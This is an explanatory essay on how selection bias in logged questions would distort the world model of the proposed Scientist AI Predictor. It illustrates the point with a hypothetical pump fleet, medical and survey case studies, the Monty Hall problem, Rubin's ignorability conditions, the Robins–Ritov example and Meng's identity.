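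Caruana and colleagues also found a lower risk among patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney trouble, had not been measured. They suggest that doctors don't usually order this test for people who look healthy, which would match the later results from Boston. But Cooper and colleagues explain that the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, with no way to tell them apart. This weakens the evidence, because some of the low risk may come from patients who were tested and had normal results.

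Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die if hospitals keep treating them as they do now. The asthma data are a real example of the difference, in the hypothetical pump case, between the forecast for the next pump somebody asks about and the advice on whether to overhaul it.

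The second half of the same paper covers a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features for each. The most predictive features counted how often a patient had been to the hospital in the previous three, six or twelve months. As with the blood tests, contact with doctors was itself a sign of risk. But while a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, a hundred or more in a year lowered it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many patients with that many visits come in for dialysis once or twice a week and get their routine care at the same time. Frequent questions to an AI could be just as ambiguous, since somebody who asks about the same pump every day may be worried about it or may be following a maintenance schedule.

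That model also assigned newborn babies a lower risk of readmission than older infants. Caruana and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that a hospital would not have sent a baby home if it had been at risk. The discharge already reflected the staff's judgement, so a model that learned from these babies that newborns are safe to send home would be relying on the judgement it was supposed to inform.

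### Digoxin and the limits of adjustment

If the log records some of the reasons for asking, a developer can try to adjust for them. Research on digoxin, an old heart drug, gives an idea of how well this might work, because it includes many observational studies and several randomised trials. Doctors have tended to give digoxin to their sicker patients. Cole and Francis (2015) note in *Trials are best, ignore the rest* that many clinicians still see it as a last resort, and that guidelines reserve it for severe or worsening heart failure after other treatments.

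*Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 52 studies with 621,845 patients and pooled them by method. The risk ratio is the risk of death with digoxin divided by the risk without it, so 1 means no difference.

| Kind of analysis | Analyses | Patients | Risk ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadjusted | 33 | 331,935 | 1.76 (1.57 to 1.97) |
| Adjusted | 22 | 245,049 | 1.61 (1.31 to 1.97) |
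| Propensity-matched | 13 | 414,604 | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.26) |
| Randomised | 7 | 8,406 | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) |

An adjusted analysis includes digoxin and other recorded features, such as age and diabetes, in a statistical model. A propensity-matched analysis uses the recorded features to estimate each patient's probability of getting digoxin, then compares treated and untreated patients with similar probabilities. In a randomised trial, patients get the drug at random, so the doctor's reasons for prescribing it cannot influence the comparison.

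Without adjustment, digoxin appears to raise the risk of death by 76%, but in the trials it made no detectable difference. The patients on digoxin were more than two years older to begin with, had weaker hearts, and were more likely to have diabetes and to take diuretics. Ziff and colleagues call this confounding by indication, and found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported a stronger link between digoxin and death.

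The table gives only a tentative measure of how much bias each method removes. If the trials' 0.99 is the true value, the unadjusted figure is 0.77 too high, the adjusted one 0.62 and the matched one 0.19. Ordinary adjustment would then remove about a fifth of the error and matching about three quarters.

But each row pools a different set of studies, and all seven trials were in patients with heart failure. Among unadjusted studies confined to heart failure or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), the risk ratio was only 1.33, compared with 2.61 in other groups of patients. Among matched studies of the same two conditions it was 1.18, so in this narrower comparison matching removes less than half of the error, which falls from 0.34 to 0.19. The result also depends on how a study measured the risk. Ziff and colleagues separately pooled the studies that reported hazard ratios, which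 compare death rates over time. For these, the adjusted figure was 1.17 rather than 1.61, and the matched figure was 1.07, with an interval that included 1. In heart failure or atrial fibrillation the matched hazard ratio was 1.00, so matching left none of the error there.

Different analysts can reach different answers from the same data. Ziff and colleagues mention three analyses of one trial of treatments for atrial fibrillation, in which doctors chose who got digoxin rather than assigning it at random. The three analyses reached different conclusions about whether the drug was safe.

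Not everyone accepts that the excess deaths are an artefact. *Digoxin Use and Adverse Outcomes in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a meta-analysis of cohort studies and later analyses of trials, takes the consistency of the association as a sign that it is valid. Consistency is weak evidence here, because doctors everywhere had similar reasons to give digoxin to sicker patients, which would bias every study in the same way. *Cardiac glycosides in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction* excluded observational studies for this reason. But the trials cannot settle the question for atrial fibrillation without heart failure. *Digoxin for atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* pools the six randomised trials that reported deaths, with 522 participants in total, and finds a risk ratio of 0.82 with an interval from 0.02 to 31.2. Digoxin could be harmless or dangerous in these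 patients, and the large observational studies cannot rule out either.

Digoxin is a treatment, so these studies measure confounding in the choice of an action rather than selection in the choice of a question. The comparison is still useful to a developer, though discouraging. The researchers had medical records with many of the relevant features and could match treated patients with untreated ones, whereas a query log has no unasked cases to match. Even then, they learned how much error remained only from randomised trials. The matched studies alone gave a risk ratio of 1.18 with a narrow interval, and nothing in their data showed that the remaining 18% increase in risk was probably bias.

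### Searches, forecasting questions and chats

The hospital cases concern professionals who ask about other people, but search engine logs, which record searches people make for their own reasons, have also misled people. The economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) ran experiments at eBay, which was paying search engines to show advertisements when someone typed its name. The advertisements looked effective because many people clicked through to the site. When eBay stopped buying them, almost all of those visitors arrived through the ordinary search results instead. They had already meant to visit eBay, and that intention led to both the search and the visit.

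eBay's experiments show that an intention can create an association on its own, because eBay could remove the advertisement and observe the result. However, they measured the advertisement's effect, not the difference between people who searched and people who did not. The equivalent for a scientist AI would be to withhold some answers at random. This would measure the effect of the answers but provide no information about situations nobody asked about.

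Google Flu Trends shows how estimates can fail when people's reasons for asking change. Google estimated the amount of influenza in the United States from the volume of related searches, and for a long period its estimates were much higher than the official ones. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) attributes the failure partly to search terms that followed the winter season rather than the disease, and partly to changes in Google's search service that affected what people typed. A similar change would also make the 16.7% forecast for pumps somebody asks about unreliable. A new button that suggests questions to users might be enough. Because the flu estimates had several faults, their total error does not measure selection bias.

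Sometimes a question contains information about its own answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) describes this problem in tests that ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. Suppose a test built in 2026 includes only questions whose answers are already known, and one question is whether a certain minister will resign before 2030. If she were still in office, the answer would not be known yet and the question would have been left out. Its inclusion therefore shows that she resigned. A model could score well on such questions without knowing anything about politics.

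A query log could have the same fault if developers add each case as soon as its outcome is known. A pump that fails in March enters the log in March, but one that survives the year enters only in December. A training set assembled in June would then include the failures among recent questions but none of the survivals. Developers can prevent this error by adding each case only after its full period has passed. They can do little about a subtler error, which arises because people seldom ask whether a minister will resign unless there is already talk of it.

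How much this matters for a scientist AI depends partly on how often people would consult it about decisions. The nearest evidence is about chatbots. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages by purpose and reports that about half asked for information or advice rather than finished work. Anthropic's Economic Index reports sort conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they resemble and by whether people hand over a task or work through it with the model.

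These usage studies show who asks what, not how large any bias is. A request for advice may come just before a decision, but the researchers do not follow users to find out what they decided or how it turned out. They also have no record of similar decisions made without asking. The Boston hospitals had both kinds of data, so Agniel and colleagues could measure how well a doctor's decision to order a blood count predicted the patient's outcome. A similar study of questions to an AI would need a list of patients, pumps or projects compiled independently of the questions, with an outcome for every entry.

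## When a Bayesian model may ignore how its data were chosen

A defender of the Scientist AI could object that a Bayesian system should not make these errors. The Predictor is meant to approximate a posterior, and Bayes' rule is the correct way to learn from evidence, so conditioning on the log should not mislead it if every record is true.

The choice of questions can still bias the Predictor's conclusions if it conditions on the wrong fact. "Pump 17 failed" and "somebody asked about pump 17, and it failed" may both be true, but they support different conclusions about the rest of the fleet. The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show, shows how much this difference can matter.

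### The rule behind a revealed fact

A car is behind one of three doors, with probability 1/3 for each, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. A contestant who conditions only on the car not being behind door 3 will give each remaining door a probability of 1/2.

Now suppose that the host never opens door 1 and always reveals a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he has a choice, and he opens door 3 with probability $q$. Then

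$$P(\text{car behind 1} \mid \text{he opens 3}) = \frac{q/3}{q/3 + 1/3} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The contestant sees the same goat behind door 3 in each of these cases, but the probability that the car is behind the contestant's own door depends on how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats. If he tosses a coin, the probability is 1/3, and the contestant should switch. If he always prefers door 3, it is 1/2. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, it is 0, and the car must be behind door 2.

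In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Grünwald and Halpern call the set of possible car positions the naive space. The sophisticated space combines each position with what the host might do. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but the contestant has to know the host's rule. Conditioning in the naive space is a shortcut that works only if the observation is equally probable for every car position compatible with it. When the host opens door 3, this requires $q = 1$. But a host with $q = 1$ opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so the shortcut fails whenever he opens door 2, and no rule makes it right for both doors.

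Grünwald and Halpern prove that the shortcut is safe under every possible rule only if the possible observations never overlap. Here they overlap, because the car could be behind door 1 whichever door the host opens. *Safe Probability* (2016) concludes from such results that conditioning on an event is inherently unsafe unless one knows that it and its alternatives form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must occur. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes other ways to update when the rule is unknown.

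A query log has the same structure. For each pump, a developer may see a failure, a survival, or nothing, if nobody asked. Seeing nothing is compatible with both outcomes, so the observations overlap. The shortcut is right only if pumps that fail and those that survive are equally likely to go unmentioned. They are not equally likely at the waterworks, because operators ask mostly about pumps that rattle.

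### Rubin's conditions

Statisticians worked out the same problem for missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The data must be missing at random, which means the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value, given what the analyst can see. The parameters of that process must also be distinct from those of the outcomes, so that learning about one set would not change the analyst's beliefs about the other. Statisticians call a process that meets both conditions ignorable.

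For a query log, missing at random means the independence $Y \perp S \mid x$ from the pump example. Distinct parameters are a further requirement, which can fail even when the log records every reason for asking. Suppose operators ask only about pumps over fifteen years old because they have learned from experience that old pumps break. The absence of questions about younger pumps is then also evidence, since it reflects what the operators know. A Bayesian who treats the operators' choice of questions as unrelated to the pumps' condition would discard that evidence.

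### Two likelihoods for one pump

To see what ignoring the selection does, let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the outcomes and $\psi$ for those of the asking. A model that ignores the selection uses the likelihood

$$L_{\text{ignore}}(\theta) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta),$$

where the product runs over the records in the log. A model that includes it uses

$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta, \psi) = \prod_{i} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\, P(S = 1 \mid x_i, y_i, \psi)}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid x_i, \theta)\, P(S = 1 \mid x_i, y, \psi)}.$$

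The denominator is there because the log lists only the cases somebody asked about. If the chance of being asked is the same for both outcomes, that chance cancels and the two likelihoods are equal.

In the noisy fleet, the probability that operators ask about a pump does not cancel, because it is higher for pumps that will fail. Operators ask about roughly 209 (45%) of the 460 or so pumps expected to fail, and about 1,041 (11%) of the 9,540 expected to survive. The rates differ because operators can hear a rattle, which is some evidence that a pump will fail.

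Take the log's record of one pump that failed, and compare the two explanations of the log from the pump example. The true one is a fleet with 4.6% failures and questions mainly about noisy pumps, and the rival is a fleet with 16.7% failures and questions at random. The full likelihood of this record under the true explanation is

$$\frac{0.046 \times 0.45}{0.046 \times 0.45 + 0.954 \times 0.11} \approx 0.167,$$

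when calculated with unrounded inputs. Under the rival explanation it is also 0.167, so the record does not favour either. The model that ignores selection compares 0.046 with 0.167 and finds the rival 3.6 times as likely.

Each surviving pump shifts this model slightly the other way, by a factor of 1.15. Over the whole log, the roughly 209 failures outweigh the 1,041 survivals, and the model favours the false explanation by a factor of more than $10^{55}$. The full likelihood still favours neither explanation. Every record was true, and both models applied Bayes' rule correctly.

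### The selection variables in the Scientist AI paper

Bengio and colleagues define their posterior in a way that avoids the contestant's mistake. Write $s_i$ for the $i$-th statement in the dataset, such as "pump 17 failed in 2026", and $v_{s_i}$ for its truth value. The paper also has a selection variable $X_i$ for each place in the dataset, whose value is the statement that ended up there. Conditioning on the dataset means conditioning on

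$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big( X_i = s_i \ \wedge\ v_{s_i} = 1 \big).$$

The Predictor's target is therefore conditioned both on the statements being true and on these being the statements collected. Grünwald and Halpern call this conditioning in the sophisticated space. The unknown true distribution, which Bengio and colleagues call $P^*$, likewise governs both which statements people collect and what is true. In principle, then, the ideal posterior accounts for selection.

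Whether a trained Predictor would do so depends on the training method. For their safety argument, Bengio and colleagues assume that the training objective averages losses over individual queries, but they do not appear to specify how those losses would account for the way records were chosen. The easiest method would be to score the Predictor's answers against logged outcomes one record at a time. The loss would then be lowest when the Predictor answers with $P(Y \mid x, S = 1)$, which is 16.7% for the pumps and is the wrong answer.

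The accuracy argument also assumes that at least one causal model in the Predictor's repertoire is correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on that model reproduces $P^*$ in full, including which statements get collected. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that their models can be programs of any length, and that a program can express any known scientific theory. But the equations in these models determine the truth of statements, not the values of the selection variables, which the paper treats as causally exogenous. The rule for what gets collected would apparently have to come from the prior. If operators asked at random under the prior, no model of pumps, however good, would be correct in this sense.

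The developers may be able to get around this within the design by storing each question as a communication act. "An operator asked about pump 17 on 3 March" then becomes an ordinary statement, and a causal model can give it causes such as a rattle. This would let the model represent the arrow from the worn bearing to the question. The model would still need a rule linking the question to whether the outcome appears in the dataset, for example that the company files an outcome only if somebody asked.

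Another assumption is that the data are informative. As the dataset grows, it must come to hold as much information about the causal model $W$ as all the observable variables $\mathcal{O}$ together:

$$I(D_n; W) \to I(\mathcal{O}; W).$$

A statement counts as observable if it has any chance of entering the dataset. At the waterworks every pump has some chance of prompting a question, so $\mathcal{O}$ includes the outcome of every pump. Anyone who knew all those outcomes could tell a fleet with 4.6% failures from one with 16.7%, but no one could tell them apart from the log alone, however long it gets. If the prior gives weight to both explanations and the log is the only source about these pumps, the requirement fails. Developers would have to meet it by adding other data, such as the waterworks' complete repair files.

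The rule against adversarial curation does not help here, because ignorability does not depend on motives. The selection is ignorable if a saboteur picks pumps by lottery, but not if a conscientious operator with a good ear picks them by sound.

### When the prior decides

A developer could respond by including the selection term and letting the Predictor learn $\psi$ from the data. The difficulty is that many values of $\psi$ fit the log equally well. Let $r$ be the chance of being asked for a pump that will fail, divided by the chance for one that will survive. Then

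$$\text{odds of failure in the fleet} = \frac{\text{odds of failure in the log}}{r}.$$

Given the log's rate of 16.7%, the fleet's rate is 28.6% if $r$ is 0.5, 16.7% if $r$ is 1, 9.1% if $r$ is 2, and 4.6% if $r$ is 4.2. All four combinations predict exactly the same log, so statisticians say that $r$ is not identified. Heckman's selection model, which economists often use for selected samples, gives a single answer only by adding assumptions.

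A Bayesian can still produce an estimate, but it comes from the prior. Suppose the Predictor starts with equal weight on the noisy fleet and on the fleet where people ask at random. After 1,250 records the weights are still equal, and its estimate for the fleet is the average of 4.6% and 16.7%, or 10.6%.

The Scientist AI's prior favours short descriptions, so it may start out favouring the short rule "people ask at random" over the true one. If the true rule, which includes rattles that nobody logs, took ten more bits to describe, the random rule would start 1,024 times as probable. The log could not change those odds, so the preference for simplicity would lead the Predictor to ignore selection and answer almost exactly 16.7%.

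This is probably too pessimistic for a system that has read more than the log. Maintenance manuals, operators' memoirs and the medical literature contain plenty of evidence that people ask about what worries them. A Predictor that had learned this could reasonably doubt that the questions were random, which is an advantage over a model trained on a table of pumps. But general knowledge is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size, and the size matters, since $r = 2$ gives 9.1% and $r = 4.2$ gives 4.6%. Checking a guess against the log would not show that it was overconfident either. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any distribution of observations is compatible with some world in which naive conditioning is right.

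### Robins and Ritov's example

A Bayesian can go wrong even when the developers know each case's chance of being asked about, for instance because they set it themselves. The statisticians James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov showed in 1997 that this can happen when the Bayesian treats the known probabilities as irrelevant.

Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, give a simple version. Each of 1,000 people has a record $x$ with perhaps 100,000 features. For each person, the researchers toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability $\pi(x)$, a function they designed and know exactly. They observe the outcome $Y$, which is 0 or 1, only after heads. They want the overall rate of $Y = 1$, which is the average of the unknown function $\theta(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid x)$. With $R = 1$ for heads, the likelihood is

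$$\prod_i \pi(x_i)^{R_i} \big(1 - \pi(x_i)\big)^{1 - R_i}\; \theta(x_i)^{Y_i R_i} \big(1 - \theta(x_i)\big)^{(1 - Y_i) R_i}.$$

The factors with $\pi$ are known constants, so they drop out when the Bayesian updates on $\theta$. If the prior for $\theta$ does not depend on $\pi$, neither does the posterior. Rubin's conditions hold, so the selection is ignorable.

No two people have remotely similar records, so observing one gives almost no information about $\theta$ for another. Suppose that a complicated rule gives half of the people a 90% chance of being observed and the other half a 10% chance, and that the outcome occurs in 30% of the first half and 10% of the second. The true rate is 20%. The researchers expect to observe 450 people from the first half, with 135 occurrences, and 50 from the second, with 5. The expected rate among the people they observe is therefore 140 out of 500, or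 28%.

If a Bayesian's prior treats each person's risk as a separate unknown, the posterior for the overall rate will stay close to the prior. If the prior instead assumes that people's risks vary around a shared unknown average, the posterior will settle near 28%. Neither prior accounts for the fact that people with a 10% chance of being observed are heavily underrepresented.

The classical Horvitz–Thompson estimator does use it. It divides each observed outcome by that person's chance of being observed, which here gives $135/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 200$ occurrences among 1,000 people, the correct 20%. Robins and Wasserman also give a margin of error for it that holds whatever $\theta$ looks like:

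$$\epsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2 n \delta^2}},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest chance of being observed and $1 - \alpha$ is the confidence level. The number of features does not appear in the formula. The guarantee is loose, however. With $\delta = 0.1$, the 95% margin is 43 percentage points for 1,000 people, and it takes 100,000 people to reduce it to about 4. The typical error is much smaller, about 2.5 points for 1,000 people in this example.

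Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores $\pi$ can be uniformly consistent, which means that no sample size guarantees that its error is small for every possible $\theta$ and $\pi$. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a Bayesian with a good prior may still do well in the actual case.

Robins and Wasserman report replies from the economist Christopher Sims, who defended the Bayesian side. He showed that a Bayesian can replace the raw data with $Z_i = R_i Y_i / \pi(x_i)$, model these values, and get an answer much like Horvitz–Thompson's. Robins and Wasserman add a related option, a prior in which $\theta$ depends on $\pi$. Sims also pointed out that the Bayesian learns nothing from the data only because the prior leaves out the assumption that $\theta$ is smooth, meaning that similar people have similar risks. *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem* (Harmeling and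 Toussaint, 2007) takes an approach similar to Sims's first reply. It extends the assumed model of how the data arose and derives likelihood-based estimators that use the known probabilities and closely resemble Horvitz–Thompson.

Robins and Wasserman accept that the first two methods work but call them "frequentist pursuit", because the Bayesian has manipulated the data or the prior to copy a frequentist answer. They reject the smoothness assumption because, with so many features, $\theta$ would have to be implausibly smooth for one person's outcome to be much help in predicting another's. They also report an argument that an honest prior should not link $\theta$ to $\pi$, because a Bayesian who has heard everything the designer of the coin tosses believes about $\theta$ should learn nothing more about $\theta$ from $\pi$.

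The dispute is therefore about whether independence between $\theta$ and $\pi$ is a neutral starting point. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) argues that it is not. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. So if the features that predict the outcome and the features that predict being observed have independent priors, their overlaps mostly cancel, and the prior puts nearly all its probability on there being little selection bias. In one of Linero's models, the prior for the bias is approximately normal with mean zero and variance $c/P$, where $P$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant. Going from 100 features to 10,000 makes the standard deviation of this prior ten times smaller, although measuring more about people is no reason to expect less bias.

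Linero shows that the data may not overcome this. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records, the estimate in that model stays heavily biased, though less so when the features are strongly correlated. He proposes letting the outcome model depend on the chance of being observed. In the example above, a model with $\pi(x)$ as an extra feature would find two groups with rates of 30% and 10% and easily get the overall rate right.

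A Bayesian who suspects selection bias has her own reason to link $\theta$ to $\pi$, which undercuts the charge of frequentist pursuit. Independent priors can accommodate some suspicion, for example when she is sure that both functions rise with age, but only if she has specific knowledge of the functions. The case for a link is stronger for questions to an AI than in Robins and Ritov's example, because a person deciding whether to ask usually has some idea of the risk.

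A Predictor that takes its context in ordinary language could run into the same problem, because it has an enormous number of possible features. However, its prior over programs need not treat whether a question is asked as independent of the outcome, since one short program could give both a common cause. Nobody appears to have worked out what such a prior implies about selection bias. Developers who choose some of the questions themselves could record the probability of choosing each one, so that the Predictor can use it. They can't do this for questions that users choose, because those probabilities are unknown.

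### Should an answer take account of the question?

Even with the right posterior, the system has to decide whether to count being asked a question as evidence about the answer. Grünwald and Halpern point out that being told something may carry more information than the fact that it is true. Similarly, an operator's question about a pump is evidence about the pump's bearing, which is why the pump example had two forecasts, 4.6% and 16.7%.

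The operator, however, already knows why she asked. Suppose she gets 4.6%, correctly takes it as the rate for all pumps with these records, and adjusts for the rattle. A rattle is about eight times as common among pumps that fail as among pumps that survive, so her estimate rises to 28%, which is right for noisy pumps in this fleet. If she gets 16.7% and makes the same adjustment, she counts the rattle twice and gets 62%. A system that takes her question into account therefore has to tell her that it has done so.

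In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor would not automatically treat the fact that someone asked a question as evidence. It is stateless, so its answer depends only on the current query. The system also treats releasing an answer as an intervention, and an intervention is not evidence about what led up to it. This seems sensible, because many queries do not come from a worried person. The guardrail sends its own queries, and a scheduled overnight run would too. For the fact that someone asked to count as evidence, the context has to state it, for example as "an operator at the waterworks asked about this pump on her own initiative".

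The guardrail clearly should take into account that a question was asked, because someone who asks whether a procedure will yield a deadly toxin is more likely than a random person to try it. Bengio and colleagues let the context for harm estimates include the user's query and, optionally, earlier queries.

Users also select which facts they type in. The Predictor computes the probability of $y$ given that $x$ is true, which differs from the probability of $y$ given that a particular person chose to mention $x$. A man selling a used pump may truthfully report that it has never leaked and leave out its age. If the Predictor conditions on his statement as a plain fact, it repeats the contestant's mistake. The system could instead record the statement as a communication act by a seller and have the Predictor estimate what a seller would leave out, but this again requires a good model of why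 people say what they say.

For the waterworks, the simplest policy may be to return both numbers, each labelled with the group of pumps it describes.

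## What retraining on the log does to the world model

A Predictor can return both the 4.6% rate for the fleet and the 16.7% rate for the pumps people ask about only while its training data support both. If each new version trains on a larger share of logged questions, and the records don't mark them as logged, its estimate for the fleet gradually moves from 4.6% toward 16.7%.

### Four training runs

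Suppose the first version of a Predictor trains on 1,000 pumps chosen at random, of which 4.6% failed. Before each later training run, the developers add records from the query logs of many waterworks. The operators there have the same habits as those in the pump example, so 16.7% of the logged pumps failed. The developers don't correct for selection, so each estimate is a simple average of all the records.

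| Run | Lottery records | Logged records | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 4.6% | 0.66 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.6% | 0.69 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 15.6% | 0.35 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 16.6% | 0.12 points |

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth if the records are a random sample. The second estimate is about 9 standard errors from the truth, and the fourth is about 102.

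The error can't exceed 12.1 points, the gap between the log and the fleet, but the stated confidence keeps growing as logged records are added. With a million logged records, the estimate would rise by only another 0.1 points, but the standard error would fall to 0.04. About 90 logged records added to the 1,000 from the lottery are enough to shift the estimate by a full point.

In the design by Bengio and colleagues, each enlarged dataset contains everything in the previous one, so unrepresentative records from one run would stay in every later dataset. Marking the logged records would avoid the problem in this example, because the Predictor could then learn a separate rate for each source. But this works only if the developers have a representative source.

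### Meng's identity

Is a small random survey more trustworthy than a self-reported dataset that covers 80% of the population? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a formula for answering such questions. Let $f$ be the fraction of the population in the data, $\sigma_Y$ the standard deviation of the outcome, and $\rho$ the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and having the outcome. Then

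$$\bar{Y}_{\text{log}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{fleet}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, Y)}{f} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y.$$

The second step follows because $S$, which is always 0 or 1, has standard deviation $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the cases got into the data, provided the recorded outcomes are accurate.

For the noisy fleet, $f$ is 0.125, the square root is 2.65 and $\sigma_Y$ is 0.209. The error is 0.121, so $\rho$ must be about 0.22. That is about 22 times its typical size under random sampling, which is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ for a population of $N$, or 0.01 for 10,000 pumps. Even if operators had asked about every pump that was going to fail, the correlation would have been only 0.58, because so few pumps fail.

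The identity also gives an effective sample size, meaning the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate on average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{7} \times \frac{1}{0.22^2} \approx 3.$$

The 1,250 logged records are therefore about as good a guide to the fleet's failure rate as three pumps picked at random, as measured by average squared error. Three pumps are a very poor guide because they would usually include no failures, which gives an estimate of 0%, and occasionally one, which gives 33%.

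The fraction appears in this formula, but the number of records does not. If a hundred waterworks with the same habits pooled their logs, they would have 125,000 records from a million pumps, and these would still be worth three random ones. The error would stay at 12.1 points, but the standard error of a random sample of the same size would shrink, so the ratio between them would grow from 22 to 218. Meng calls this growth with the size of the population the "Law of Large Populations". *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on passively collected data in social systems, similarly finds that more data is a very inefficient remedy for bad sampling.

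Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as about 400 answers from a random sample. A researcher who calculated an ordinary confidence interval from the 2.3 million answers would get a very narrow one around the wrong number.

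Meng concludes that small, high-quality sources deserve far more weight than their size suggests. In the fourth training run, the log supplies 99% of the records. If the developers instead weighted each source by its effective sample size, 1,000 for the lottery and 3 for the log, the log would get 0.3% of the weight and the estimate would stay at 4.6%. However, to calculate the log's effective sample size, the developers need to know $\rho$, which they cannot learn from the log alone. Meng could calculate the correlation for 2016 because he knew from the election results how people had voted.

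### The vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was another rare chance to check large samples against the truth. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
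|---|---:|---:|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Census survey's intervals missed it in almost every wave.

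Facebook invited its active users to take its survey, and the Census Bureau contacted the roughly 81% of households on its list for which it had an email address or mobile number. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. All three gave extra weight to groups that were underrepresented among the respondents. The Census survey did this for education and race, among other things, and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May. Apparently respondents differed from non-respondents in ways these categories didn't capture.

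The two large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors were only a few points in January and grew later. The same problem could mislead a developer who compared successive versions of a world model to see whether pumps were becoming less reliable.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objects that Meng's framework does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias or help to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first objection matters because Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, which includes effects such as misleading question wording, so an effective sample size below 10 does not reflect selection alone. On trends, their comparison with the official count is direct evidence that the two large surveys got the slope wrong, whatever the cause.

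Similar results from India make it less likely that this was peculiar to American surveys. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for one with a median of 2,700. But a small sample doesn't by itself prevent error. Bradley and colleagues also looked at three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official figure.

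### Testing on held-out records

Developers usually test a model on records they kept out of training. Suppose they train on 1,000 of the 1,250 logged pumps and test on the other 250. The model predicts about 42 failures among these, and about 42 occur. It looks calibrated, meaning that events it gives a certain probability happen about that often.

The test can even favour the wrong model. A common score is the log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The expected scores for two models that give every pump the same probability are:

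| Probability given to every pump | Log loss on held-out log records | Log loss on the whole fleet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16.7% | 0.451 | 0.256 |
| 4.6% | 0.553 | 0.186 |

A developer who chose between these models by their scores on the log would discard the one that is right about the fleet. Bengio and colleagues let developers choose among saved versions of the Predictor only by measures derived from the fixed dataset. If logged questions dominate that dataset, developers will choose the version that fits the log.

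Testing on next year's questions, or on another waterworks' log, would not expose the fault either, as long as operators ask for the same reasons. The model that treated asthma as protective against pneumonia passed its test on held-out patients in the same way. Epistemic caution, another of Bengio and colleagues' safeguards, also does not detect the problem. A Predictor violates it when it assigns near-certainty to something and the posterior does not, but here the two agree.

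Developers can detect the fault by testing each source separately. Suppose they hold back 200 of the lottery records. The model from the fourth run predicts 33 failures among them, and about 9 occur. If they draw the test records at random from the whole pool, only about 1% will come from the lottery, and the discrepancy will barely affect the average score. Developers without a lottery sample could get comparable evidence from audit questions about randomly chosen situations.

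### Predictions that share a mechanism

A false rate learned from one log can affect predictions about things nobody asked about. Requirement 3.32 in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper is that every future variable must have a past counterpart with the same causal mechanism, the function that determines a variable from its causes. They justify this by noting that the laws of physics do not change. The requirement lets the Predictor apply what it has learned from old cases to new ones, but errors would presumably carry over too. The paper does not discuss selection bias in connection with this requirement, so the examples here are inferences from the design.

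Suppose the waterworks' ventilation fans use the same kind of bearing as its pumps. If the model has learned from the pump log that these bearings wear out quickly, it will probably overestimate how often the fans break down, even if the log contains no questions about fans.

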